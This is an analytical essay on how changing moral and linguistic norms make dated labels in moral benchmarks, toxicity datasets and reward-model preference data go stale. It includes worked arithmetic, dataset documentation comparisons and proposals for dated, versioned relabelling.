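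Harsher judgments of racial slurs are inclusive in that they agree with the views of the people the slurs insult. In New Zealand, for example, the public increasingly disapproves of "coconut", a slur aimed at Pacific people, and most Pacific respondents objected to it. Respondents may also have learned more about the history of such words, but nobody asked them, and some may only have learned which answer sounds respectable. The harsher judgment is easy to defend, because racial contempt is wrong, but the survey can't show whether people reached it through moral learning or whether they treat anyone better. Eidelson warns that growing attention to signals of respect can distract from treating people as equals.

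In the New Zealand surveys, the share of respondents who rejected the blasphemous phrase fell until 2021, then partly recovered. Someone who thinks only harm makes an act wrong would see the fall as people abandoning a mistaken prohibition. Shweder would point to moral codes that condemn degrading sacred things even when nobody suffers. Inclusion doesn't settle the matter, because believers are among those affected, and Christians object to the phrase much more often than people without a religion.

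Some of the fall could also have happened without anyone changing their mind. The gap between Christians and people without a religion was 31 points in 2025, so if the second group replaced the first in a tenth of the population, objections would fall by about three points. The later rise is harder still to call progress, since there is no new fact or argument in the surveys to explain it. The phrase also contains the f-word, so neither the fall nor the rise is purely about religion.

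When the United States switched to "intellectual disability", Rosa's Law kept the legal meaning the same, so the switch did not rest on a discovery about the condition. The change does well on inclusion because people with the diagnosis and their families campaigned for it. "Latinx" does worse because few of the people it describes use it for themselves. In both cases the new word is mainly a way to show respect, and people can have a moral reason to use it once others understand it that way.

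Using a polite term can signal more than respect. Eidelson compares capitalising "Black" with wearing an American flag pin. A patriot may avoid the pin because observers would assume conservative politics. A writer who respects Black people may likewise keep the lower-case "black" to avoid endorsing a wider political outlook or seeming to reproach others. An annotator who treats the lower-case letter as a sign of contempt would misjudge that writer. If everyone adopts the capital, this ambiguity will fade, but the capital will no longer show any special respect.

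### Is a wider idea of harm a better one?

Nick Haslam calls the broadening of words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "prejudice" concept creep. A strong defence of it is that the older concepts left out real injuries. Before activists named sexual harassment in the 1970s, many women had no accepted term for what their bosses did to them, and other people could dismiss it as flirting. The new term helped women to complain and employers to recognise a pattern. On Buchanan and Powell's account, this would be progress through better concepts.

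Critics fear that serious words lose their force when people apply them to minor events. If "trauma" covers both torture and an unpleasant meeting, a listener learns less from hearing that someone is traumatised. Wider concepts can also lead institutions to punish small offences too severely. Haslam sees both benefits and drawbacks.

Shen-yi Liao and Nat Hansen (2022) answered part of this criticism. They found that English speakers have many ways to mark degrees when using words such as "racist" and "sexist", as in "a bit racist" or "extremely sexist". A speaker can therefore call a mild case racist without equating it with a severe one, but a yes-or-no toxicity label doesn't record that difference.

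Labelling a remark offensive can also do harm by changing later behaviour. Some universities have distributed a guide that interprets the question "Where are you from?" as telling the person that they are not a true American. Eidelson notes that a professor may ask every student this, but an Asian American student usually can't tell whether that is so. Classifying the question as offensive can protect students from a real and repeated slight. But a professor who knows the rule and asks anyway then seems not to care how the question sounds, which gives the student more reason to take offence than before. Similarly, he suggests that treating misunderstood arguments as insults could expose gay students to more remarks that they have reason to find offensive.

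Whether a broader concept is an improvement depends on the case. There is a good case for calling it progress when the broader meaning lets people report a harm they had long suffered. But if people call milder remarks "harassment" only because they now rarely see severe cases, as happened with the blue dots in Levari and colleagues' experiment, they haven't discovered anything about those remarks.

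### When opinion turns back

Reversals make it hard to treat the newer judgment as the better one. Americans' acceptance of gay and lesbian relations, for example, grew for two decades but has fallen since 2022. If newer judgments were always better, both the rise and the fall would be progress. But if gay and lesbian relations have been morally acceptable throughout, only the rise brought more people to the right answer.

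Buchanan and Powell's theory is consistent with the fall. They argue that people become less inclusive when they see outsiders as a threat, so moral gains can be lost. Kitcher also doesn't assume that progress continues by itself. Both accounts allow that a newer majority can be wrong where an older one was right.

Acceptance is still well above its 2001 level, but the argument that only this long-term trend counts is weaker for the c-word. New Zealanders' rejection of it fell until 2021, and by 2025 more than half of that fall had reversed, so people are more tolerant of the word than in 2013 but less tolerant than in 2021. Knowing why rejection rose again would be more informative than either comparison. If people had come to understand how the word demeans women, as Verian's explanation suggests, the rise could be moral learning. If the new survey panel was simply stricter, the rise doesn't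 reflect a change of judgment.

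## What do dated labels do to moral benchmarks and reward models?

A model tested against old labels gains points for agreeing with the people who supplied them, even where most people now disagree. If the older majority was right, a fixed test set does some good by preserving their answers. But anyone who reads the score as agreement with people today will misjudge the model.

### The ceiling on a benchmark score

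If a benchmark has two possible answers, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", and 2 per cent of its labels go out of date each year, about 11 per cent will be outdated after six years. A model that perfectly reproduces the old norms would then score 100 per cent, while a model that matches present judgment on every item would score about 89 per cent, because it loses a mark for each outdated label.

Real models also make mistakes on items whose labels are still current. Let *d* be the outdated share, *c* the model's accuracy on the other items, and *u* the share of outdated items on which it gives today's answer. Then

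benchmark score = (1 − *d*)*c* + *d*(1 − *u*)

agreement with people today = (1 − *d*)*c* + *du*

The table compares a model that always gives today's answer to the outdated items with one that always gives the old answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged items | Benchmark score | Agreement with people today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current norms | 90 | 80.1 | 91.1 |
| Old norms | 80 | 82.2 | 71.2 |

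If a share *d* of the labels is outdated, the benchmark ranks the worse of two such models first whenever their accuracy on the unchanged items differs by less than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 12.4 percentage points when 11 per cent of labels are outdated, and 3.1 points when 3 per cent are.

Real models probably follow a mix of old and current norms. Two models trained on similar text probably give old answers to many of the same items, so outdated labels would affect both scores equally and leave the ranking correct. A wrong ranking is more likely if developers have trained only one of the models on data from the benchmark's own period.

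The last few points on a nearly solved benchmark are the least informative. If 11 per cent of the labels are outdated, a model can score above 89 per cent only by giving the old answer to some of those items. A model that scores 95 per cent must give the old answer on at least 6 per cent of the benchmark, so it can agree with people today on at most 94 per cent of items. At a score of 98 per cent, the maximum is 91 per cent. A rise from 60 to 85 per cent is more informative because outdated items can account for at most 11 of the 25 points.

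Outdated labels can distort a comparison between models even on a large test set. The standard commonsense test in ETHICS has 3,885 items, so a two-point lead is about 78 items, more than chance would usually produce. But if 11 per cent of the labels were outdated, that would be over 400 items, and a model could gain the whole lead by giving the old answer to 78 more of them than its rival. Labels that were wrong from the start have the same effect. A model that agreed with the two philosophers who audited ETHICS would have scored about 81 per cent on their sample from its utilitarianism part.

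Safety evaluations of language models often include hate-speech benchmarks, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that fixed benchmarks could make models look safer than they are. By the formulas above, a benchmark's score overstates a model's agreement with people today if the model gives the old answer to more than half of the outdated items, and understates it if the model does so for fewer than half.

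### From a majority to a habit

Benchmarks only measure a model, whereas preference data change how it behaves. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the Bradley-Terry rule, a common way to turn people's choices between two replies into scores. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

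Only the difference between the scores matters. If a share *p* of people prefer A, the difference should be ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a user jokingly calls themselves the r-word after a mistake. Reply A repeats the word, and reply B jokes along without it. When the developer collected the data, 70 per cent of annotators preferred A, so the reward model learned a gap (A's reward minus B's) of ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. If only 45 per cent would prefer A today, the gap should be ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20.

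The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best trade-off multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A rather than B by

e^((*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)/*β*)

With a weight of 0.1, the result is the human odds raised to the tenth power:

| Votes | Prefer A, % | Score gap | Odds of A multiplied by | Chance of A if it was 50% before, % |
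|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 0.85 | about 4,800 | 99.98 |
| Current | 45 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 12 |

With the old votes, the chatbot would repeat the word almost every time, although three in ten of the original annotators preferred the other reply. The small penalty causes this exaggeration, and the age of the votes determines which reply it favours. With a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot would give A 70 per cent of the time with the old votes and 45 per cent of the time with the current ones.

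A fall of 25 points would take about 17 years at 1.5 points a year, the rate at which Americans' acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose. A nine-point fall would take six years. If support for A fell from 70 to 61 per cent, the chatbot should still give A about 99 per cent of the time. But if support fell from 55 to 46 per cent, the chatbot should give A 17 per cent of the time instead of 88. Old votes therefore cause the largest errors where the original majority was slim.

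These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and developers may deliberately stop short of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's models for social chat. One version won 70.7 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but a measure of how deeply users engaged was 2.9 per cent lower. The team has since tried to keep such win rates below 65 per cent.

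### Random errors and drift

Random labelling errors weaken a preference but don't normally reverse it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, but annotators accidentally pick the wrong reply in 10 per cent of cases, A's expected share falls to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 per cent. A keeps its majority at any error rate below 50 per cent, and collecting more votes makes that majority easier to detect. But if preferences have changed since the labels were collected, more votes from the same old date only make the reward model predict the old preference more reliably.

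Drift also tends to concentrate on particular topics. Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons on each of 100 topics, and 5 per cent of the 10,000 labels no longer match what people prefer. If the 500 outdated labels are scattered at random, each topic has about five, and the reward model can still learn the right preference for every topic. If they make up all the labels on five topics, the model learns the reverse of current opinion on those topics. Overall label accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases.

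Nie and colleagues' results support the claim about random errors. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair matched unanimous verdicts 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for a model trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.8 per cent before training. There were fewer unanimous pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, but training on noisy votes clearly still improved the model. There seems to be no comparable experiment with years-old preferences about offensive replies, so only the arithmetic supports the contrast with drift.

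### Who gets the wrong answers

Most users would notice little if a reward model were out of date on five topics in a hundred. Who is affected depends on which way opinion moved. If an insult has become unacceptable, the people it targets will still see it in replies that annotators once found funny. People whose way of living has become accepted may get lectures about it.

Switching to another reward model may not help. Elle tested seven open reward models on questions from American opinion surveys and found that they tended to favour the same groups' views. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't remove the bias. But Elle didn't compare opinions from different years, so the shared bias isn't evidence of ageing.

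Dialect can also affect the scores. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples in which reward models changed their choice when the same replies appeared in African American Language. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), every reward model tested preferred standard English on some topics and a dialect on others.

The clearest errors concern reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the affected communities judge 300 posts containing the n-word, the homophobic f-slur or "bitch". For the two slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' judgments more closely when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language models and moderation systems on the same posts. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. On the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the community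 majority less often than expected by chance.

The annotators disagreed widely, with an alpha of only 0.06 for the n-word, so even a good system couldn't have matched them closely. A system trained on little in-group conversation would make the same mistakes, so the results don't show that the systems had learned an older norm.

### Tests of ageing preference data

Reward models can go out of date within weeks, though not necessarily because norms have changed. Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on batches of preferences collected between September and December 2024. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly in existing conversations. Guessing would score 50.

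| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's performance dropped sharply on the October batch but hardly changed after that, which doesn't look like a gradual change in taste. The December model predicted both old and new choices well, and that would be hard if annotators had begun to prefer the opposite kind of reply. The organisers kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant while the chatbot and its conversations changed, so the September model was probably failing on unfamiliar material. The annotators were also judging how engaging the replies were, not whether they were offensive.

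In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgment more directly. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, and repeated six of the choices in every session. The 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

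The researchers also trained a Bradley-Terry model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. In three of four tests, the error rate for the 153 least consistent people rose with the number of questions since training. Constant random inconsistency would cause many errors but not this rise, so some of these people had probably changed how they weighed the patients' circumstances. But the researchers selected this group partly because their choices followed different patterns in different sessions, so some of the later error is a result of the selection.

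The study can't show whether people had thought harder or grown tired. It is also about individuals, whereas a reward model for the public would become outdated only if many people changed in the same direction.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) studied preferences that change over time, using data in which the changes were simulated. Ordinary preference training did worse on this data than a method designed for drift. The result shows how drift could affect a chatbot, but not how much drift has occurred.

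Nobody appears to have asked a new group of people to judge the same pairs of chatbot replies several years later. We therefore don't know how many of the preferences in Anthropic's 2022 data have reversed, and the claim that changing norms have made reward models worse remains theoretical.

### Language models as judges

Developers can get new labels by asking a language model to judge replies, but its judgments may reflect outdated norms about what is acceptable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises this problem for courts, though without measuring it, and questions whether judgments of negligence in 2025 should rely on a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic.

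Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models to estimate how people in various countries would answer World Values Survey questions, then found the survey round closest to each estimate. On average, the closest round was 4.5 years older than the country's latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7.0 years older for Claude Opus 4.8, with the other two models in between. Telling the models the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

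This method can show that a model lags behind the latest survey but not that it is ahead, because there is no newer survey to compare it with. A model whose estimates for a country are current but imprecise would therefore also seem to lag. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of slightly more than one round, compared with 0.67 to 0.97 rounds for the models. Three of the four models also placed countries further towards values such as tolerance and gender equality than the latest survey did. Most countries had been moving in that direction, so a simple lag doesn't explain this result.

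*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest of three survey rounds best, at least for countries whose opinions they already represented fairly well. The researchers suggest that present-day annotators may have pulled the models towards recent opinion, but they didn't test this. Their result is compatible with that of Daryani and colleagues, who also found the latest round closest when they averaged over countries. Neither study asked a model to choose between two replies, so neither shows that language-model judges apply old norms.

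If some judges reproduce old preferences, developers who use them to label new conversations could make those preferences look current. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns of a wider loop, in which models learn people's values and then influence them, so that biased beliefs become entrenched across a society. It calls this "value lock-in".

### Why one old dataset may matter little

Current chatbots rarely depend on a single set of preference votes. The public datasets used to train the reward models in *Rejected Dialects* include the helpfulness half of Anthropic's 2022 data and at least six other collections. Nie and colleagues added new preferences throughout their project. They also benefited from newer prompts: their measure of how deeply people engaged rose by 10.6 per cent when they trained the chatbot on users' prompts to its latest version instead of prompts to earlier versions.

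However, mixing old and new votes helps less than one might expect. In the r-word example, equal numbers of old and current votes would give reply A 57.5 per cent support. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the chatbot would still give A about 95 per cent of the time. Current votes would have to make up more than 80 per cent of the total for it to favour B. New data on other subjects wouldn't correct this preference directly, so a large and recent dataset could still leave it in place.

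Written principles are another reason to expect old votes to matter less. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that developers now improve models mainly through written constitutions, scoring rubrics and automatic checks. In an afternoon, a developer can add a sentence telling the model not to repeat the r-word, without waiting for thousands of new votes.

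But some preferences are hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's choices, such as votes for stories and acceptances of academic papers. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria accounted for 61 to 85 per cent of the preference that could be predicted. None of these tasks measured offence, but whether a joke is affectionate or cruel may be similarly hard to reduce to rules.

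A new rule can also change a model's answers without making it better at telling which cases the rule covers. *Policy Over Purpose* added a statement to the hate-speech policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average estimate of the chance of a violation fell by 6 percentage points for hostile uses and 13 for reclaimed ones, so the change had mostly made it less likely to flag slurs in general.

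## How should benchmarks and preference data be dated and refreshed?

Developers can correct for old labels only if they know when people gave them and under what conditions. A full record needs the date of the text, the date of the judgment, a description of the annotator pool, the protocol and each person's answer. For the comment "Typical gammon at table four", the record might look like this after two rounds of labelling:

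| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Comment written | June 2015 | June 2015 |
| Judgment given | May 2019 | May 2026 |
| Annotator pool | British adults from an online panel | Same panel, matched on age and sex |
| Protocol | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| "Toxic" votes | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The comment's date suggests that the writer meant ham, so the 2019 annotators probably misread it. With ten votes per round, the drop from six to three could be chance, but a researcher can rule out new instructions as the cause.

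### Datasheets and data statements

Two well-known templates for documenting datasets cover most of these details. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) asks creators when they collected the data, whether the data originated in the same period, and who took part. It has no separate question about when annotators gave the labels, so Jigsaw could have answered the questions about dates without mentioning when its crowd workers judged the comments. The questions about maintenance are more useful for drift, because they cover whether and how often creators will update the dataset and whether they will keep older versions available.

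Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a template for documenting language data, in the same year. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They ask for the time and place of the text and the dates of the annotations. They want the annotation dates because definitions of demographic categories change, but the dates are just as useful for studying changes in judgments. They also ask for the annotators' ages, first languages and training, and similar details about whoever wrote the guidelines.

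To protect privacy, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing annotators collectively, without attaching details to individuals. This makes drift harder to study, because researchers who want to reweight one round to match another need to know how each group of annotators voted. Dataset creators could publish each group's vote totals across all the anchor items, which would allow reweighting without revealing anyone's answers.

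### What existing datasets record

The main datasets record some of these details but seldom all of them:

| Dataset | Date of text | Date of judgment | Annotators | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Given for each comment | Not given | Nearly 9,000 crowd workers | Individual judgments |
| Scruples | November 2018 to April 2019 | Soon after posting | Anonymous Reddit users | Tally of votes |
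| ETHICS (short moral scenarios) | Spring 2020 | Spring 2020 | Crowd workers in three countries | One agreed label |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Varies by source | 2020 or earlier | 137 crowd workers, nearly all long resident in the US | Usually one person's answers |

Dataset creators can add some missing information after release. TensorFlow added the comments' timestamps in a later version of its copy of Civil Comments, and VentureBeat reports that Jigsaw added the individual judgments after the first release. Crowdsourcing platforms normally log the time of each answer, so Jigsaw may still be able to add the dates of the judgments.

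The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is better suited to reweighting. According to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), 8,472 people gave 135,556 labels to 39,565 social media posts from 2019, and the dataset records eight annotator attributes. About 3.4 labels per post is too few to learn much about any single post, but researchers could compare groups of annotators across the whole set.

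### How to refresh a dataset

A refresh that keeps old and new scores comparable could work as follows:

1. Before the first release, the maintainers choose a random sample of items as anchors and store every answer to them with its date.
2. At each refresh, a comparable annotator pool judges the anchors again under the old protocol, along with a new random sample of the other items.
3. The maintainers compare two random halves of the new annotators to measure the noise floor, and look for changes that exceed it.
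4. They publish the new labels as a new version and leave the old version unchanged.
5. Developers test their models on both versions and report both scores.

The sample should be random because maintainers who relabel only the items that look outdated will overestimate drift in the whole dataset and miss drift they didn't expect. If they also want to change the instructions, they need a crossed design.

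Most benchmarks also need new items. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle passages that conflict with what they know about events, recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions and reporting results on new questions separately. Replacing old questions changes both the period covered and the difficulty. Suppose a model scores 88 per cent with the labels from 2020, 84 per cent with new labels on the same items, and 79 per cent on new items. Relabelling accounts for four points of the drop and the new material for five. If the developer published only the 79 per cent score, readers might think the model had got worse.

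Developers should also save their models' answers. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in AI-written research reports, allows comparisons over time by using a frozen version or by scoring saved answers against a named version. With saved answers, a developer could score a 2023 chatbot against 2026 labels even if the chatbot was no longer available.

### Is a changed label a correction?

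Maintainers of other benchmarks already have strict versioning rules. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer tasks, treats results as comparable only within one release. Each correction produces a new release, and the old one stays unedited. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes version numbers for a text-embedding benchmark. A change in the second number means new tasks that don't affect existing results, and a change in the third means bug fixes or new documentation.

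If a worker misread a scenario in the ETHICS benchmark in 2020, the maintainers should correct the label and announce the mistake. If the worker accurately reported the opinion of 2020 and opinion then changed, the old label is still a correct record of 2020. In that case, the maintainers should put the new label in a new major version, because it changes what the benchmark measures. Calling the change a bug fix would erase the evidence of drift.

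*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) recommends refreshing questions more often when their subject changes faster, for example every week for current events. By that reasoning, slang might need new labels every year, while judgments about kicking a dog could wait a decade. The survey also recommends retiring a benchmark once models score above 90 per cent with little variation. That rule could keep an outdated moral benchmark in use, because a model that matches current opinion would score below 90 per cent if enough labels were out of date.

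### How many people to ask

Suppose the maintainers want to detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of people who call a comment toxic. They use the usual 95 per cent test and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. The number of people needed in each round is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent test and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and 0.05 is the five-point change to detect. Detecting a ten-point change would require about 390 people per round, and a 2.5-point change about 6,300. New Zealand's surveys of offensive language, with about 1,500 people each, are almost large enough to detect a five-point change.

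Collecting 1,570 answers per item would be impractical for a large benchmark. The standard commonsense test of ETHICS has 3,885 items, so it would need 6.1 million judgments, or about 34,000 hours of work at 20 seconds per judgment.

Measuring the average change across a group of items is much cheaper, because each person can judge many of them. One person's answers are not independent, though, since a strict annotator tends to be strict throughout. If each person judges *m* items and their answers correlate at ρ after allowing for differences between the items, the number of judgments needed rises by a factor of

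1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 comments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The maintainers then need about 9,260 judgments from 185 people, or just over 50 hours of work. They should measure slurs and ordinary swear words separately so that opposite changes don't cancel out.

Published advice on the number of annotators per item doesn't transfer easily from one dataset to another. Inel and colleagues estimated how many annotators each task needed for a stable agreement score, and found six for 969 video and concept pairs but 85 to 95 for 20 tweets about disasters, although people agreed more about the tweets. The small number of tweets probably explains most of the difference. These estimates concern agreement within one round, and detecting a change between rounds may take more annotators.

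### Rounds, versions and dated rulings

Some organisations already release updated toxicity datasets. The labelling company Surge AI published a free one in early 2022 and an updated version that September. In *Free Toxicity Dataset (September 2022)*, Scott Heiner explained that language constantly changes, giving the example of "let's go Brandon", a coded insult to Joe Biden that had filled social media a year earlier. New posts help a classifier learn such phrases, but they don't show whether people now judge older posts differently.

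Dynabench's hate-speech dataset, published in 2021, came from four rounds in which annotators wrote posts to fool the current classifier. The developers trained a new classifier on the results before the next round. Later classifiers were harder to fool and did better on the test sets. However, the rounds used different text and followed one another closely, so the dataset can't be used to measure norm change either.

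AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has numbered versions. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazard categories. A chatbot's grade depends partly on how often its replies break the test's rules compared with those of reference models. If MLCommons revised the rules, the software that applies them or the reference models, an unchanged chatbot could get a different grade. Someone would have to score the same replies under both versions to find out how much of the difference came from the test.

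Ofcom's rulings on offensive language offer a precedent for judging old material by the standards of its time. Ofcom published new research on offensive language in September 2021, but when it ruled on seven cases in May 2022, it used its 2016 research because that was current when the programmes were broadcast. Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters* (2022) explains this and tells broadcasters to continue using the 2021 research to comply with the rules. Ofcom didn't expect the new findings to change its approach fundamentally, so the choice of survey may have made little difference to the rulings.

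The same principle would work for AI. If a developer released a filter in 2021, it is fair to use labels from that year to judge whether the developer acted responsibly, and right to use current labels to decide whether to keep using the filter.

### Preference data and written principles

For preference data, developers also need to keep the prompt and both replies exactly as the annotator saw them. If the majority preference has changed, developers should give the old votes less weight or leave them out, because adding new votes may not be enough to outweigh them.

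Before using a separate reward model to train a chatbot, developers can test its scores on anchor pairs that people have judged again. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which Keswani and colleagues describe as training a model on people's choices without an explicit reward model. These developers have to test the chatbot itself for outdated preferences.

Revising written principles is an alternative to relabelling. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A company can revise such a document quickly, and readers can compare the dated versions.

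An explanation can also stay valid longer than a list of forbidden words, since "Don't demean people for a disability" needs no revision when a new insult appears. Written principles may therefore reduce the need for old votes in training. But the model still has to recognise which words people find demeaning, and it learns this from text and judgments made at particular times. Developers also need current labels to test whether the model applies a principle as they intended, because a new rule can have side effects, as it did with ShieldGemma.

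### Who decides when to revise?

Somebody still has to decide when a label or principle needs revising, and whose opinion counts. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), which covers subjective judgments of city scenes, proposes negotiating revisions and keeping several sets of labels for the same items where groups interpret a category differently. It acknowledges that this raises questions about representation, authority and resources. A toxicity benchmark could likewise keep separate labels from the general public and from the people a slur targets. Developers would still have to choose which labels to use, but everyone could see their choice.

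A developer that controls a benchmark may be tempted to revise it after a bad score, or to keep old labels that favour its model. Announcing the refresh rule in advance makes this harder. For example, the maintainers might promise a refresh every three years, or sooner if answers to the anchor items move by more than five points.

Benchmarks also need a limit on automated changes. In *DeepFact*, AI agents help to revise the benchmark's verdicts, and people recheck the benchmark once the agents have updated more than about 5 per cent of them. A similar limit would be sensible for moral labels, since a language model may repeat the norms of its training data.

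### The cost to annotators

Each refresh requires more people to read abuse. Wang and colleagues found that only nine of the papers they reviewed discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. Precautions in those papers included mental health support, regular check-ins and letting annotators leave at any time.

Annotators should be free to leave, but their departures can distort the results. Suppose half of a pool would label a set of comments toxic. One annotator in ten leaves because the work is distressing, and 80 per cent of those who leave would have chosen "toxic". Among those who remain, the share is (50 − 8) / 90 = 46.7 per cent. If nobody left the previous round, this drop of more than three points would look like growing tolerance of abuse. Organisers should record how many people leave each round, and after which comments.

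### Should a benchmark follow opinion on basic rights?

In 2001, when most Americans did not accept gay or lesbian relations, a benchmark that followed the majority would have penalised a chatbot for saying there was nothing wrong with a gay couple. Regular refreshes would eventually have reversed the label, but whether the benchmark treated gay people as equals would still have depended on the latest survey.

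Fixing the answers permanently is risky because the people who write them may share the prejudices of their time. It would be better to report two scores. One would measure how well a model predicts a particular public's views, using dated, regularly refreshed labels. The other would measure whether the model respects people's basic rights, using answers that follow from published principles. Maintainers would revise those answers only for a stated reason, such as evidence of a harm they had overlooked, and not because majority opinion had changed.

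Many items would clearly belong to one score. Whether viewers accept the c-word in a late-evening comedy is a question of opinion, while whether a landlord may turn away a tenant because of race is one of rights. Language about disability can involve both. The choice between "disabled people" and "people with disabilities" should follow the current preferences of the people described, but mocking them would still be unacceptable if public taste changed.
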